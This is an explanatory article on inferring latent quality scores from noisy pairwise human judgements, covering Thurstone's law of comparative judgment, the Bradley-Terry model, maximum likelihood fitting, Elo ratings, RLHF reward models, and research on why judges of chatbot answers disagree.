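# Estimating the latent value of items from noisy human judgements

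## What is being estimated when people compare answers?

The latent value of an item is a quality score that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from people's judgements. The item may be a chess player, a search result, an audio recording or an answer from an AI system. Judgements differ from person to person, and sometimes from one day to the next for the same person, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate each item's score. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a scientific basis in 1927, in work on how people compare physical stimuli and attitudes. One of its main uses today is training chatbots. Developers collect human choices between pairs of answers, use them to score answers, and train the chatbot to give answers that score higher.

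Whoever makes the comparison is the judge. The literature also uses critic, annotator, labeler, rater and evaluator for the same role.

### From choices to a training signal

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Programmers can easily write down the reward for a video game, since the game keeps score. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about a tax form or a sick child, so RLHF puts people's choices in the formula's place. The usual procedure runs as follows:

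1. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions, give it a large set of prompts, and sample several answers to each prompt.
2. Judges look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until the answers that judges chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers that judges rejected.
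4. Developers train the language model to write answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop on Atari games and simulated robots. Their judges watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. In less than an hour, the judges made 900 comparisons, which were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for chatbots. At OpenAI, they hired 40 contractors and fitted a reward model to rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. They wrote that the training moved the model towards the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and not towards human values at large.

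*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now being one component of a longer training process. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. AI systems also supply some of the judgements, though the leading developers have not disclosed what proportion. These changes do not remove the estimation problem. A method that skips the reward model still has to infer some measure of how much better one answer is than another from the same win-or-loss records.

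The reward model also has to score the new answers that the language model produces in training, which no judge has seen. A mistake about what judges value affects those scores too, and training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

### Why judges compare instead of giving marks

According to Lambert, developers commonly train reward models on comparisons between answers, although they could ask judges to mark each answer out of ten. Some interfaces let judges record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

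The main reason to ask judges for comparisons rather than marks is consistency. Suppose that one judge gives two answers 6 and 7, and a more generous judge gives the same answers 8 and 9. Their marks differ, but both judges prefer the second answer, which is all we need to know to choose between the two. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, make the same point about thumbs-up ratings, which can mean different things to different people, whereas the meaning of "this one is better than that one" is clear. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, report that assessors in listening tests calibrate a numerical scale differently, and that comparisons lead to lower measurement error and less fatigue.

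Researchers who built the early RLHF systems ran into the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which brought the method to text, reports that in early trials people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. Both observations come from working experience, not controlled measurements of human judges. Christiano and colleagues did run one direct test, but it used scores computed from the task's true reward instead of human scores. On the robotics tasks, fitting to comparisons worked much better than fitting to scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

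A fixed set of marks carries at least as much information as the comparisons derived from it, because anyone can put the marks in order but nobody can recover them from the order. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) considers this argument for marks and tries to identify the settings in which comparisons are still preferable. A judge who compares two answers directly may make smaller errors than the same judge who marks each answer separately, so whether it is better to ask for comparisons depends on how much noisier the marks are.

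Comparisons also have drawbacks. They don't show how good the answers are overall, because the choices would stay the same if every answer became worse by the same amount. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not even be correct, only better than the alternative. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of items, and many pairs add little information. Goldberger and Rudi therefore recommend ratings for a first rough sort and comparisons for separating the items near the top. Putting two answers side by side can also draw attention to the wrong things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparison amplifies slight and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style. Its evidence comes from language models acting as judges, so it is at most suggestive about people.

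### Latent value and its three sources of noise

The idea that choices reflect a hidden score has been part of RLHF from the start. Christiano and colleagues treated their fitted reward as a "latent factor" that explains the judge's decisions. In statistics, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes each comparison as a noisy sample of some function of the two items' underlying qualities.

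Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, give a compact definition. The two researchers, at University College Dublin, assign every item x a latent value v(x), and they connect it to preference by a single rule:

x is preferred to y exactly when v(x) > v(y).

The value v(x) is something "that we can't measure but only estimate". Their reason for positing it is that judges pick the better item with great confidence in some pairs and hesitate over pairs that are more alike, which is what one would expect if each item had a position on a scale. (It is also what one would expect if each judge had a separate scale, and some researchers doubt that there is one true value at all.)

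Under this definition, the true values determine which answer is preferred, so a judge who picks y when v(x) is higher than v(y) has made an error. The definition fixes only the order of the answers, so values of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy it as well as values of 1, 2 and 300. Any claim about how far apart two answers are requires a further assumption about how the size of the gap affects how often judges choose the worse answer.

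Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos attribute the noise in the estimates to three sources:

- the subjective criteria on which judges often rely;
- differences between judges in how important those criteria are;
- poor perception of the differences between two items.

They add that any method of estimating v can introduce its own randomness. They list the three sources in one sentence and measure none of them. Their simulation draws every verdict from one shared list of true values, so it contains no judges who differ in what they care about. The three sources are best read as hypotheses about where noise comes from, and there may be others. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when the difference between the options is enormous.

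Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, offer a more exact version of much the same picture, developed for tasks such as rating how toxic an online comment is. They describe an item by a long list of observable features X₁, X₂ and so on. Each judge has a personal weight ω for every feature, and the judge's impression of the item is the weighted sum

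θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + …

A judge who considers swearing irrelevant to toxicity gives that feature a weight of zero, while another judge may give it a large weight. Differences in the weights therefore represent the first two sources on the Dublin list, which are whether a feature counts at all and how much it counts. A cutoff represents the third. A judge cannot reliably compare two items when the judge's impressions of them differ by less than this cutoff.

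### Three answers and three judges

In an invented example, three answers to the same question are scored from 0 to 3 on accuracy and brevity. Answer A is fully accurate but far too long, B is reasonably good on both criteria, and C is concise but wrong. Three judges agree on all of these scores but weight the criteria differently. Each judge's overall score for an answer is the sum of its accuracy and brevity scores, each multiplied by the judge's weight for that criterion.

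| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Judge 1 (weights 0.8, 0.2) | Judge 2 (weights 0.3, 0.7) | Judge 3 (weights 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Judge 1 ranks the answers A, B, C. Judge 2 ranks them C, B, A, although the two judges agree on the facts. Judge 3 puts B first and has no preference between A and C. Each judge fits the Dublin definition with a separate v. No single v fits both judge 1 and judge 2, since it would have to place A both above and below C.

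The third source of noise shows up in judge 2's scores for B and C, which differ by only 0.1. Judge 2 may well not notice so small a gap, and will sometimes pick B. Judge 1 also picks B over C, but by a margin of 1.4. The two choices look identical in the data, even though judge 1's is a firm preference and judge 2's is close to a coin toss.

The table does not yet show the first source, because all three judges use the same two criteria and interpret them the same way. It would appear if a fourth judge also cared about a friendly tone, or if one judge took "accurate" to mean free of errors and another took it to mean complete.

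### Random error and systematic difference

More data affects these kinds of noise very differently. Random error has no consistent direction, so it averages out as judgements accumulate. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of judgements, so averaging a hundred judgements cuts the error to a tenth of that of a single judgement. Judge 2's slips between B and C are random, so if judge 2 perceives the gap at all, enough repetitions will show C slightly ahead.

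A systematic difference between judges has a consistent direction, so repeating the question does not average it out. Judge 1 prefers A to C by 1.8 points, and judge 2 prefers C to A by 1.2. Asking each of them a hundred times would measure this disagreement very precisely but would not reduce it.

Whether recruiting more judges reduces error depends on the target. Narimanzadeh and colleagues aim to estimate the average impression in a whole population of judges. Differences between judges then behave like random error, because each judge is one draw from the population and a larger sample comes closer to its average. But researchers may want the estimate to exclude the influence of some feature. Narimanzadeh and colleagues give the example of the ethnicity visible in a commenter's profile picture, which should have no bearing on whether the comment is toxic. If the average judge gives that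 feature some weight, the estimate converges on a biased value as more judges are added.

Real judgements contain a good deal of both. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers shared an understanding of the task, yet they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired judges 46% of the time on one summarization task and 38% on judging positive sentiment. An agreement rate cannot show how much of the shortfall came from close calls and how much from different standards. The results for their summarization models, however, suggest that judges shared a habit. After 60,000 human judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and judges preferred the results even to summaries written by people. One explanation the researchers offer is that some judges checked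 for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, more judgements from the same people would only have measured that habit more precisely.

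## How are scores computed from comparisons?

Two standard assumptions, both from the 1920s, link the gap in value between two items to how often judges pick the worse one. The Thurstone model assumes that judges' errors follow a normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, assumes a slightly different curve that makes the arithmetic easier.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

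Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a person who compares the same two items several times, such as two samples of handwriting, will not always give the same verdict. He concluded that an item's perceived value fluctuates around a central value, and that the judge picks whichever item has the higher perceived value at that moment.

Thurstone wrote the central value as S, and later work calls it the latent value v. The dispersion σ is the standard deviation of an item's perceived value, and it is large for an ambiguous item that the judge perceives very differently on different occasions. The correlation r measures whether the perceived values of two items rise and fall together. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both handwriting samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine sample makes the one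 beside it look worse.

Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, go through the derivation. If the two perceived values are normal, so is the difference between them, with mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. The judge prefers item 1 whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

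where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Solving for the gap gives the law of comparative judgment:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices for item 1, converted into standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 0.67 and 98% gives 2.05.

The full equation has too many unknowns. Each pair of items supplies one observed proportion, and if each pair also has its own correlation, the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, most of which add an assumption to the one before:

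- Case I: one judge compares every pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs. Five items then give ten proportions and nine unknowns, which is enough to solve the problem.
- Case II: a group of judges compares every pair once each. The equation stays the same, but perceived values must now be normal across the group.
- Case III: r is zero, so the square root shrinks to √(σ₁² + σ₂²).
- Case IV: the dispersions are similar, and the equation becomes approximately S₁ − S₂ = 0.707 x₁₂(σ₁ + σ₂), which is easier to solve by hand.
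- Case V: all the dispersions are equal. With that common dispersion as the unit, S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂.

Tsukida and Gupta write that Case V is the most popular version and that the correlations need only be equal, not zero. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal dispersions without testing them.

*Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which Case V gets the distances between items wrong. Specimens A, B and C are successively better but also more ambiguous, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. B is better than A by one standard deviation of A, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of B, so the gap from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B. Yet judges pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs, because the extra ambiguity cancels the extra distance. Applying Case V to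 these choices would give equal estimates for the two gaps.

Case II matters most for chatbots because developers collect judgements from many people. Thurstone was less sure of it than of Case I. He thought it safe to treat a group like one fluctuating judge, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Judges 1 and 2 in the earlier example are split in this way, since they weighted accuracy and brevity differently.

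### The Bradley-Terry model

The second model starts from odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 4 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this condition to a 1955 paper by Good and show that it leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

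A short version of the argument runs as follows. Choose any item as a reference, and let πᵢ be the odds that item i beats it. By the multiplication rule, the odds that i beats j are the odds that i beats the reference times the odds that the reference beats j, which comes to πᵢ × 1/πⱼ. Converting the odds πᵢ/πⱼ back into a probability gives

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The number πᵢ is the item's strength. Its natural logarithm is the latent value, vᵢ = ln πᵢ, and in terms of v the same formula is

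P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(vᵢ − vⱼ))

The model computes the probability that a judge prefers the higher-valued of two items as the logistic function of the difference in their latent values. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The Bradley-Terry model also follows from Thurstone's picture of fluctuating impressions if the fluctuations have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological explanation for each distribution. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it is approximately normal, which gives the Thurstone model. If it is the largest of those stimuli, it is typically Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, nobody needs to choose between the explanations, because the two models make nearly the same predictions. If A beats B two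 times in three and B beats C two times in three, A should beat C about 24.2 times in 30 under the Thurstone model and exactly 24 under Bradley-Terry. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, also reports that the two give very similar results in applications, and prefers Bradley-Terry, the logistic version, because it has more extensions.

Several people found the model independently. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001) begins with chess tournaments in which each player meets every other equally often and the number of wins settles the ranking. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the same formula in 1952, and Bradley developed it for taste tests. Lester Ford found it in 1957.

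Both models assume a judge always picks the item with the higher perceived value, however small the difference, and never declares a tie. Thurstone doubted this was exactly right for very small differences, but set the problem aside.

### Finding the best-fitting scores

The proportion of wins determines the score gap between two items. When there are three or more items, the gaps estimated from different pairs are usually slightly inconsistent. The standard method is then maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

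Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times that judges preferred i to j. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Its logarithm is

ln L = Σ wᵢⱼ [vᵢ − ln(e^vᵢ + e^vⱼ)]

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to ln L, so the slope with respect to each vᵢ is zero. Differentiating gives

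slope for item i = Wᵢ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

where Wᵢ is the item's total number of wins, nᵢⱼ is the number of times that judges compared i with j, and pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i wins. The sum on the right is the number of wins that the model leads us to expect. The slope is zero exactly when each item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Take an invented example in which judges compare each pair of three items 30 times. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. A's total is 20 + 24 = 44 wins, B's is 10 + 20 = 30, and C's is 10 + 6 = 16. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these totals:

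| Pair | Observed wins for the first item | Model probability | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 of 30 | 4/(4 + 2) = 0.667 | 20 |
| B and C | 20 of 30 | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667 | 20 |
| A and C | 24 of 30 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.800 | 24 |

The latent values are the logarithms of the strengths: ln 4 = 1.39 for A, ln 2 = 0.69 for B, and ln 1 = 0 for C.

In general no formula gives the solution in one step, but Zermelo found a simple way to approach it. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, derives it by rearranging the zero-slope condition into

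new πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

and applying it again and again. Suppose that all three items start with a strength of 1. The first pass gives A 44/30 = 1.47, B 30/30 = 1 and C 16/30 = 0.53, so that A is 2.75 times as strong as C. The ratio rises to 3.50 on the second pass and 3.76 on the third, and settles at 4. Newman grouped the terms of the same equation differently and obtained an iteration that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

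The invented figures obey the multiplication rule for odds exactly, so the expected wins match the observed wins in every pair. In real data, usually only the totals match. Bradley works through a taste test of four variations of a product, with 372 comparisons. The second variation beat the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, while the model gives 115.9 expected wins. The four variations won 66, 205, 56 and 45 comparisons in total, and the expected totals of 65.99, 205.03, 55.99 and 44.99 agree to within rounding error. The experimenters never compared the third variation with the fourth, but the model uses the results of each against the first two to estimate that the third would win about 62% of the time.

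Once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the scores depend only on each item's total wins, so very different records can produce the same scores. Suppose that A beat B in all 30 of their comparisons, B beat C in all 30 of theirs, and C beat A in 16 of 30. The totals are again 44, 30 and 16, so the scores are again ln 4, ln 2 and 0, although judges now slightly prefer C, the lowest-scoring item, to A, the highest-scoring one.

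The model's fit has to be checked pair by pair. Bradley compares the observed and expected counts in each pair with a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the differences between them grow. For the circular record, the statistic is about 51. If the model were true, a value above 3.84 would occur only one time in 20. For the taste test, the statistic is 2.0, well within the ordinary range. Bradley writes that the model usually fits data from food and consumer testing. Where it did not, he often found that one or more items had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever such an item came up.

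### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the data can't determine the zero point and researchers choose it by convention. The example sets C's score to 0, while Newman sets the average score to 0, which makes an item's strength equal to its odds of beating an average item. With Newman's convention, the strengths in the example become 2, 1 and 0.5.

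The comparisons also do not determine the unit of the scale. If every latent value and every dispersion in the Thurstone model doubles, the gaps between items double, but so do the fluctuations, and the judges make the same choices at the same rates. The choices therefore determine only the size of each gap relative to the noise. Thurstone made this explicit by using the dispersion as the unit of measurement, which he later called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. The Bradley-Terry formula also has a built-in unit, in which the difference between two perceived values has a standard deviation of about 1.81.

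Scores from different groups of judges may therefore not be comparable, even when the judges value the same things. If a careful panel and a hurried panel share the same latent values, but the hurried panel's judgements have twice the dispersion, the gaps between its scores will be half as large. Someone who saw only the smaller gaps could not tell whether the items were close in quality or the judges were careless.

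The scores form an interval scale, which Tsukida and Gupta compare with Celsius and Fahrenheit. It makes sense to say that one gap between scores is twice as large as another, but not that one item is twice as good as another. The definition of latent value alone fixed only the order of the items. The relative sizes of the gaps come from how often judges choose each item, together with the assumed error curve.

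Thurstone justified the normal curve by defining the scale as whatever spacing of the items makes impressions normally distributed, rather than by claiming to have discovered that they are. The definition can still be tested, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one item normal should do the same for its neighbours. He wrote that proving the normal curve passed this test better than other curves would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement, but that he had no such proof.

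### When there is no finite solution

Suppose A and B are the only items, and A wins all 30 comparisons. A gap of 5 between their scores gives this result a probability of 82%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.9%. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes the likelihood.

Ford's 1957 paper gives the general condition for avoiding this. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains the two ways this condition can fail. If judges never compared items across the two groups, there is no basis for relating the two groups' scores. If they did and one group won every time, raising all of that group's scores together always improves the fit.

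Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each winner to each loser, it must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that a unique finite solution exists if and only if the network of wins is connected in this way.

Scores can still be finite when one item wins every comparison with another. In the circular record above, A beat B in all 30 comparisons, but B beat C and C sometimes beat A, so a path leads back from B to A and every score is finite. Thurstone's own fitting method fails on such a record because it converts each proportion into standard deviations separately, and 100% converts to infinity. Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood partly because it avoids this problem, which it does as long as Ford's condition holds. When the condition fails,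 switching to the Thurstone model does not help, because it has no maximum-likelihood solution either (*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, 2014).

The usual remedy is to add invented evidence. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models* adds a small count to the win record, but warns that different choices of count can lead to different rankings. Newman prefers a prior, an assumption about the scores made before any data arrive. He treats every probability of beating an average item as equally likely, which is equivalent to giving each item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. For the pair in which A won all 30 comparisons, Newman's prior reduces the gap from infinity to about 3.7, which gives A a 97.6% chance of winning the next comparison.

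### How precise the scores are

Suppose that judges prefer A to B 64 times in 100. The odds are 64 to 36, and the estimated gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(64/36) = 0.575. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is

√(1/64 + 1/36) = 0.21

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from 0.17 to 0.98, so A's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 73%. A hundred judgements are enough to show that A is probably better, but they give only a rough idea of how much better.

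The formula follows from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which for a single pair is np(1 − p), where n is the number of comparisons and p the probability that A wins. The standard error of the estimated gap is one divided by the square root of this curvature. It is smallest when the items are evenly matched, in which case a hundred comparisons give a standard error of about 0.2. If A wins 99 times in 100, the standard error is about 1, because one more chance win for B would have changed the estimate a lot. Thurstone noticed the same problem in 1927 and recommended giving lopsided proportions less weight when fitting the scale.

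Comparisons with other items also make the estimated gap between two items more precise. In the three-item example, the 30 direct comparisons between A and B would on their own give a standard error of 0.39 for the gap between their scores. Including the comparisons of both items with C reduces it to about 0.33. Bradley gives the general method for computing the uncertainty of all the scores at once.

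These standard errors cover only random error, and they assume that the judgements are independent.

### Elo ratings

Chess organisations do not usually refit every player's score after every game. They use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which adjusts two ratings at a time. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) sets out the standard version. Before a game between A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the system computes A's expected result:

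p = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

After the game, A's rating changes by

K × (result − p)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, here 16. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the two start level, the winner gains 8 points. If A starts 200 points ahead, A gains only 3.8 points for a win but loses 12.2 for a defeat.

The formula for p is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. One unit of v equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that both the zero and the scale of chess ratings are matters of convention, which historical players' ratings pin down. The table converts between the scales, with the last column showing the gap that the same win rate would give in Thurstone's Case V:

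| Elo gap | Stronger item wins | Bradley-Terry gap | Case V gap (in dispersions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 76% | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 91% | 2.30 | 1.89 |

The pair with 64 wins in 100 is therefore about 100 Elo points apart, with a standard error of about 36 points. The spacing also depends on the assumed curve, as the last column shows. A 91% win rate represents four times the gap of a 64% win rate under Bradley-Terry, but about 3.7 times under Thurstone.

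Elo's update also follows from the likelihood. For a single game, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's score is the result minus p, which is the bracket in Elo's formula, so each update is a small step that raises the likelihood of the latest game. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, meaning that it follows the slope one noisy observation at a time, and proves that it learns the Bradley-Terry scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) reports that Elo's original version used the normal curve, as Thurstone's model does, but that its update did not follow the slope of the Thurstone likelihood. Nearly all current versions use the logistic curve.

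Since the step size never shrinks, Elo ratings never settle, and they depend on the order of the games. Suppose that A and B start level and win one game each. Maximum likelihood rates them equally, but Elo leaves the winner of the second game about 0.7 points ahead. This is acceptable for chess players, because their strength changes over time and recent games should count for more. When the items are fixed texts, there is no reason to give the latest comparison extra weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once as the alternative. For those who keep Elo, it recommends recomputing the ratings on 1,000 random resamples of the record to see how much they vary.

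### From a table of scores to a reward model

All of these methods produce a table with one score per item. A table is enough for ranking chess players or chatbots, but not for training a chatbot, because a new answer has no entry in the table. The comparisons also violate Ford's condition. Judges only compare answers to the same prompt with each other, so no chain of wins connects an answer about tax to an answer about a sick child.

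The way out is to compute the score from the item's properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bradley Terry model*, describes an early version by A. Springall, in which an item's log-strength is a weighted sum of measured features:

vᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

Suppose the features of an answer are its length and its number of factual errors. The comparisons then determine only two weights, however many answers there are, and anyone can score a new answer by measuring its length and counting its errors. The rule about win totals also applies to features. With the weights that maximize the likelihood, the total length of the answers that judges chose equals its expected value under the model, and the same is true of their total number of errors.

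In a reward model, a neural network replaces the weighted sum and computes the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The network learns the features from the text, so nobody has to list them. As in Bradley-Terry, the probability that the judge picks the chosen answer is the logistic function of r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), and developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the network gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.5, the probability is 67%, and training pushes the two scores further apart in proportion to the remaining 33%. If the scores were reversed, the push would be about twice as large.

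A flexible enough network may rank every recorded pair correctly, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between rewards grow, just as it did when A won all 30 comparisons. Developers can limit this growth by penalising large rewards or stopping training early. Each prompt also now has its own arbitrary zero point. Because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, adding any amount to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves every probability unchanged. The network will assign rewards to an answer about tax and an answer about a sick child, but the comparisons contain no direct evidence about which answer is better.

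## What happens when judges use different criteria?

If nobody has defined "better", each judge has to decide what it means. One checks an answer for mistakes, another looks for missing points, and a third picks whichever answer reads more pleasantly. Even if every judge is careful and consistent, their verdicts are not noisy estimates of the same value, so averaging them may not bring the estimate any closer to the value the developers want.

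In an invented case, developers ask judges which of two answers about a tax form is more accurate, and by "accurate" they mean free of mistakes. Answer A contains no mistakes but leaves out two deductions. Answer B lists every deduction but gives one wrong deadline. Suppose that 40% of judges understand "accurate" as the developers do and 60% take it to mean complete. Suppose also that every judge picks the answer that fits their own reading 90% of the time. A's expected share of the choices is then

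0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

If all the judges had understood the question as the developers did, A's share would have been 90%. With 100 judges, a 95% confidence interval around 42% runs from about 32% to 52%. With 10,000 judges, it runs from about 41% to 43%. The estimate is ten times as precise, but it is still 48 percentage points below the share the developers wanted to measure. In Bradley-Terry scores, the judgements converge on a gap of 0.32 in favour of B, while A would lead by 2.20 under the developers' standard. The standard error covers only random error, so it would shrink as judges were added and would not reflect this bias.

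Many methods for combining judgements assume that all judges use the same criteria. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators. One family of methods, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every item has a single hidden correct label and treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable judges. Applied to many questions like the one about the tax form, such a method would tend to adopt the majority's answers and give lower reliability ratings to the 40% of judges who had understood the question correctly.

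Xu and Jurgens separate random variation in judgements from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. Ambiguous tasks and differences in the judges' experience and values both produce systematic variation. For instance, community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. On less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, demographic differences do not consistently explain disagreements.

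### What judges of chatbot answers disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often and why people disagree about answers from language models. The researchers used two datasets built largely from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four judges compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five judges rated each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the samples with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

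They counted a pair as divergent if judges disagreed about which answer was better, unless every judge had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divergent. To find out why, they read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

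| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
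| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and judges disagreed over answers of 356 and 53 words. Earlier work found that judges prefer longer answers on average, but the average doesn't show that many individuals prefer shorter ones.

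The evidence only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than judges' mistakes. They count a pair as divergent even if one judge strongly prefers A and another only slightly prefers B, and the slight preference could be a mistake when the answers are close in quality. Stronger evidence is that judges significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of these disagreements are unlikely to come from judges misperceiving small differences.

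Identifying the causes also takes interpretation. Three of the researchers separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. A related measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. Some of the disagreements may come from judges who share a criterion but weight it differently.

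### What a reward model learns from divided judges

Developers commonly reduce several judges' verdicts to a majority vote before training a reward model, so a pair on which judges split three to one looks the same as a pair on which all four agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training reward models on each dataset and checking them on 500 held-out pairs.

The reward models scored two answers almost as far apart when judges were sharply divided over which was better as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2 marks, put the answers 1.57 marks apart when judges agreed on the better one, 1.34 apart when judges strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 apart when most judges called the pair a tie. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to favour one group's preferred answers almost as strongly as if all the judges had agreed.

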